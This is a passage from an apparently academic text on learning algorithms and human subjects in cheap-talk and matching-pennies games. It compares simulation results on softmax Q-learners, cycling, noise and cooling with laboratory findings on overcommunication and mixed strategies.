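No run ended at full revelation, not even those that started there. A score of 0.997 still involves some pooling, such as four pairs of pooled states with all other states separate. Learning can still end at full revelation with positive probability, because full revelation meets the conditions of Theorem 2.

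Calvano and colleagues attribute the result to heavy exploration in the early rounds, which creates the lasting pools, described under the third check, near the ends of the range. When the temperature fell much more slowly, the learner nearly always reached full revelation.

The simulations depart from the theorems' assumptions in two ways. They keep the learning rate constant, while the theorems require it to shrink towards zero. The theorems also require the temperature divided by the square of exploration to approach zero, but here that ratio is 0.0001/0.001², or 100.

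The second departure affects which ties survive. By the formula in the third check, a sender in state 0 could keep up to 14 synonyms in equal use at these settings, although in the theory only the middle state can keep any. Even so, no score falls below the theoretical floor. This is evidence that the floor holds outside the theory's assumptions, but we can't tell from a score whether each run met all three conditions the floor depends on.

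With a bias of 0.1 or 0.2, all the runs ended in cycles. One or more pools at the top of the range stayed fixed. Below them, senders kept adopting the messages of higher states to get higher replies. Eventually the lowest state's message was sent only through exploration, so the reply to it moved towards 0.5. Senders in states somewhat below the middle then adopted that message, which separated them from the lower states that had copied them, and the process, which Calvano and colleagues compare to an escalator, continued.

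The constant learning rate can't fully explain the cycles, because the runs without bias used the same rate and converged. A constant rate can keep a policy moving by itself, though, because each new payoff shifts the estimates by the same fraction.

Both sides had higher average payoffs during the cycling than in the best static equilibrium. The messages kept changing, but receivers who knew the current policy could still interpret them. Slower cooling helped when interests were aligned, but under bias it eventually lowered the sender's payoff. A designer who doesn't know whether interests are aligned therefore can't choose a cooling rate that is best in both cases.

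### How noise and cooling can mislead

Simulated probabilities can be very uneven even when two messages pay exactly the same. One cause is payoff noise combined with a constant learning rate. The estimate then never becomes exact, because recent payoffs always carry the same weight. Its standard deviation settles at

noise × √(learning rate / (2 − learning rate))

where "noise" is the standard deviation of a single payoff. At a learning rate of 0.05, this is 0.16 times the noise, about as accurate as a plain average of 39 payoffs.

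If the noise is 0.01, two tied entries typically differ by 0.0023, which is 23 times the final temperature in the simulations. The softmax odds are then billions to one, so the sender uses the message with the higher estimate almost exclusively. Frequent use soon corrects an estimate that is too high by chance, but a message whose estimate is too low by chance can stay unused for a long time.

The two messages would still have equal probabilities when averaged over many runs, although the sender hardly ever mixes within a run. Averaging over seeds can therefore make the sender seem to mix evenly between tied messages when each run settles on one of them at random.

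A learning rate of 1/n on the n-th trial eventually removes the noise, but with noise of 0.01, each entry needs about 20,000 trials before the typical difference between two entries falls to 0.0001. It is simpler to update the entries with exact expected payoffs in one set of runs and add noise in another.

Calvano and colleagues don't list the size of the noise among their settings, but they report that the middle state typically ends up mixing over several messages. This mixing would be hard to observe in a single run if the noise were much larger than the temperature.

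Fast cooling can produce uneven probabilities without any noise. Suppose two messages pay the same, but early experience leaves their entries 0.002 apart. At a temperature of 0.01, the odds of choosing the higher one are 1.2 to 1, so the learner keeps trying both and the difference shrinks. If the temperature drops to 0.0001 before that happens, the odds are nearly 500 million to 1.

The learner then tries the neglected message only through exploration. With 21 states, 21 messages and an exploration rate of 0.001, this happens about once every 440,000 rounds for a given state. The odds against that message would still be about 500 to 1 after 10 million rounds, but the difference would be gone after 100 million. Stopping a run too early could therefore make it look as if a softmax learner can sustain unequal mixing.

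### When the receiver learns too

In *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, Condorelli and Furlan (2024) simulated a similar game in which the receiver is also a softmax learner. Their results seem to conflict with Theorem 4, because play converges even when the sender is biased.

| Setting | Exact receiver | Learning receiver |
|---|---|---|
| States and messages | 21 of each | 6 of each |
| Replies available | Any number | 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 |
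| Learning rate | 0.05 for the sender | 0.1 for both players |
| Temperature | Falls to 0.0001 | Falls from 0.1 towards zero |
| Uniform exploration | 0.001 | None |
| Outcome under bias | Cycles | Nearly always an equilibrium |

Condorelli and Furlan tested 101 bias levels from 0 to 0.5, with 1,000 runs at each. A run counted as converged when both policies had changed by less than 0.1% over 10,000 consecutive rounds, and all the baseline runs met this condition. They then compared each player's policy with the best response to the other's and found that most runs had reached an exact equilibrium. The exceptions occurred near the bias levels where full revelation stops being an equilibrium or babbling becomes the only one, and the average loss from not best responding was at most about 0.00085.

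Their results also include direct evidence of equal mixing. In the most common final policies, a sender who uses several messages in one state sends them equally often. These policies come from individual runs, so averaging over seeds didn't create the even split.

Condorelli and Furlan cooled their learners much more slowly than Calvano and colleagues did, relative to what the learners had to estimate. While the temperature falls by 63%, Condorelli and Furlan's sender updates each entry about 5,600 times if it tries all messages equally often, compared with about 23 times for Calvano and colleagues. Condorelli and Furlan's players reach full revelation when the bias is close to zero, which fits the finding that slow cooling leads to full revelation when interests are aligned.

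Part of the conflict disappears once we look at which equilibria exist with six states. These are the two most informative partitions at each bias, with pool sizes counted from the lowest state:

| Bias | Most informative | Second most informative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 to 0.15 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4 |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 2, 4 | 1, 5 |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1, 5 | Babbling |

When the bias is between 0.1 and 0.3, play in the simulations reaches either the best or the second-best equilibrium. As the bias rises, play switches to the second-best equilibrium when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between the two, shortly before the second best becomes the best.

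In the partitions 1, 2, 3 and 1, 5, the lowest state has its own message. The third check showed that such an equilibrium can be stable even with an exact receiver, so from the checks we would expect learners to converge to these partitions.

The partition 2, 4 needs a different explanation. With an exact receiver, spare messages used as synonyms in either pool would make it unstable. If a spare message were instead used only through exploration, the receiver would reply 0.5 to it. At a bias of 0.17, the sender in state 0.2 wants a reply of 0.37 but gets 0.1 from its own pool's message, so it would switch to that spare message.

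The receiver's limited set of replies can prevent the first problem. Suppose the sender uses the same two synonyms in states 0 and 0.2, and the receiver replies 0.1 to each synonym. If the sender starts to use one synonym slightly more in state 0.2, an exact receiver raises its reply to that synonym. A receiver limited to multiples of 0.1 keeps replying 0.1 until the average state in which the synonym is sent exceeds 0.15. This receiver also uses softmax, so its average reply still shifts a little at higher temperatures. Below a temperature of roughly 0.002, the shift is too small to make the disturbance grow.

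Without uniform exploration, the second may not happen, because the sender stops trying poor messages as the temperature falls and the receiver gets no new experience to push its reply towards 0.5. Condorelli and Furlan also gave the sender nine messages for its six states. The sender learned to avoid the redundant messages, and the receiver's replies to them gave the sender no reason to try them again.

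Cooling also freezes play. The players typically converge in under a million rounds, and after a million the temperature is about 0.0007. From then on, a sender would try a message whose payoff is 0.01 below that of its best one less than once per thousand runs on average, however long the runs continued. Freezing can explain why play stays where it is, but not why it nearly always settles at an equilibrium, because a policy can freeze anywhere.

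A learning receiver alone doesn't remove the conflict. Calvano and colleagues prove that their results also hold when the receiver gradually approaches the exact reply, if the receiver learns much faster than the sender. In Condorelli and Furlan's game, both players learn at the same rate.

Simulations that change one setting at a time could distinguish these explanations. With six states and a bias of 0.17, a learner that faces an exact receiver and never stops exploring should leave the partition 2, 4 but sometimes settle at 1, 5. If it cycled in every run, that would cast doubt on the third check's objection to Theorem 4.

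Condorelli and Furlan varied the learning rate and cooling rate and found the same general pattern, and slower cooling brought play closer to the best equilibrium. But when low states were more likely than high ones, the receiver earned less than under babbling. This can't happen in an exact equilibrium, because a receiver can always ignore the messages, so the result is harder to reconcile with convergence. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for it.

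### People in matching pennies games

Laboratory experiments can test whether people choose actions with the probabilities a mixed equilibrium predicts. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt (2001) had 50 economics students play three matching pennies games once each, with 25 students in each role. At (Top, Right) and (Bottom, Left), Row earned 40 cents and Column earned 80 cents. At (Bottom, Right), Row earned 80 cents and Column earned 40 cents. At (Top, Left), Column earned 40 cents, and Row's payoff was the only one that changed between games.

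| Row's payoff at (Top, Left) | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time in all three games, but the students in Row's role responded strongly to their own payoffs.

Logit equilibrium predicts deviations in these directions, as the second check showed for a similar game, but one temperature doesn't fit both roles. In the 320-cent game, given the other side's observed choices, Top paid Row 11 cents more than Bottom, and Right paid Column 37 cents more than Left. Matching the observed choices would require a temperature of about 3.5 cents for Row and about 22 cents for Column. These temperatures are rough estimates because each role had only 25 people, so one person accounts for 4 percentage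 points, but the difference between them is large.

This experiment also can't show how people divide their probability between equally good actions, because the payoff differences meant that neither side was close to indifferent. The students played each game only once, so they had no chance to learn.

Goeree and Holt note that the deviation persists when people play repeatedly. They cite *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria* (1995), in which Ochs studied a matching pennies game with a similar asymmetry.

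Friedman and Zhao (2021), in *When are mixed equilibria relevant?*, compared matching players in random pairs with population mean matching, in which a player's payoff depends on the average choice of the other side. The equilibrium predicted behaviour relatively well under population mean matching. Averaging removes much of the luck from each payoff, so it may help people notice small differences between nearly tied options, much as lower noise helps a Q-learner.

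Players' average behavior can match an equilibrium even if their play keeps cycling around it. In *Testing the TASP*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2010) added a fourth action, called Dumb, to two versions of rock-paper-scissors to separate stable from unstable equilibria. Each version has a single equilibrium, in which players choose Dumb half the time, but learning theory predicts that the equilibrium is stable in only one version. Since the equilibrium probability of Dumb is the same in both, differences in how often people choose it can reveal the effect of stability.

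### People in cheap-talk games

Human senders tend to communicate more than theory predicts. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, Cai and Wang (2006) tested the Crawford–Sobel model in the laboratory. Messages carried more information about the state than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers relied on them more than they would in that equilibrium. Yet average payoffs were very close to the equilibrium prediction.

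Like the people in this experiment, the cycling learners of Calvano and colleagues transmit more information than the best static equilibrium. But the learners also earn clearly more than they would in that equilibrium, and the people didn't, so similar messages don't imply a similar mechanism. Condorelli and Furlan acknowledge that their learners fit the human data poorly, because those learners match equilibrium more closely.

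Many researchers explain the excess communication with level-k reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and each more sophisticated player responds to someone one step less sophisticated. Most people stop after a few steps, so their messages remain partly truthful. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Hsieh and Wang (2016) had Taiwanese participants play versions with three and five states. They again found too much communication and could sort participants into level-k types.

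A dislike of lying is another possible cause. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, used team decisions and compared strategic with non-strategic communication to separate the two explanations. The vast majority of truthful behaviour in the strategic setting was a best response to the senders' beliefs, so most honest senders were not, by their own beliefs, giving up money to tell the truth.

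Both explanations make these experiments a poor test of equal mixing. Words such as "the state is 3" have a meaning before the game begins, and a sender who dislikes lying doesn't regard two messages as equally good just because they pay the same. By contrast, messages have no prior meaning for a softmax learner that starts from babbling.

A laboratory test of ties would need unfamiliar symbols and a computer that gives exactly the same reply to two of them. The test should record each person's choices separately, because a group average of 50% could mean that half the people always send one symbol and the rest always send the other. Some of Friedman and Zhao's treatments let players specify a mixture directly, which would help. If people learn as softmax Q-learners do, each person's choices should approach an even split, whereas under the Roth–Erev rule each person would keep a different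 ratio. About 40 independent choices per person would usually be enough to distinguish an even split from the 72% that Example D requires.
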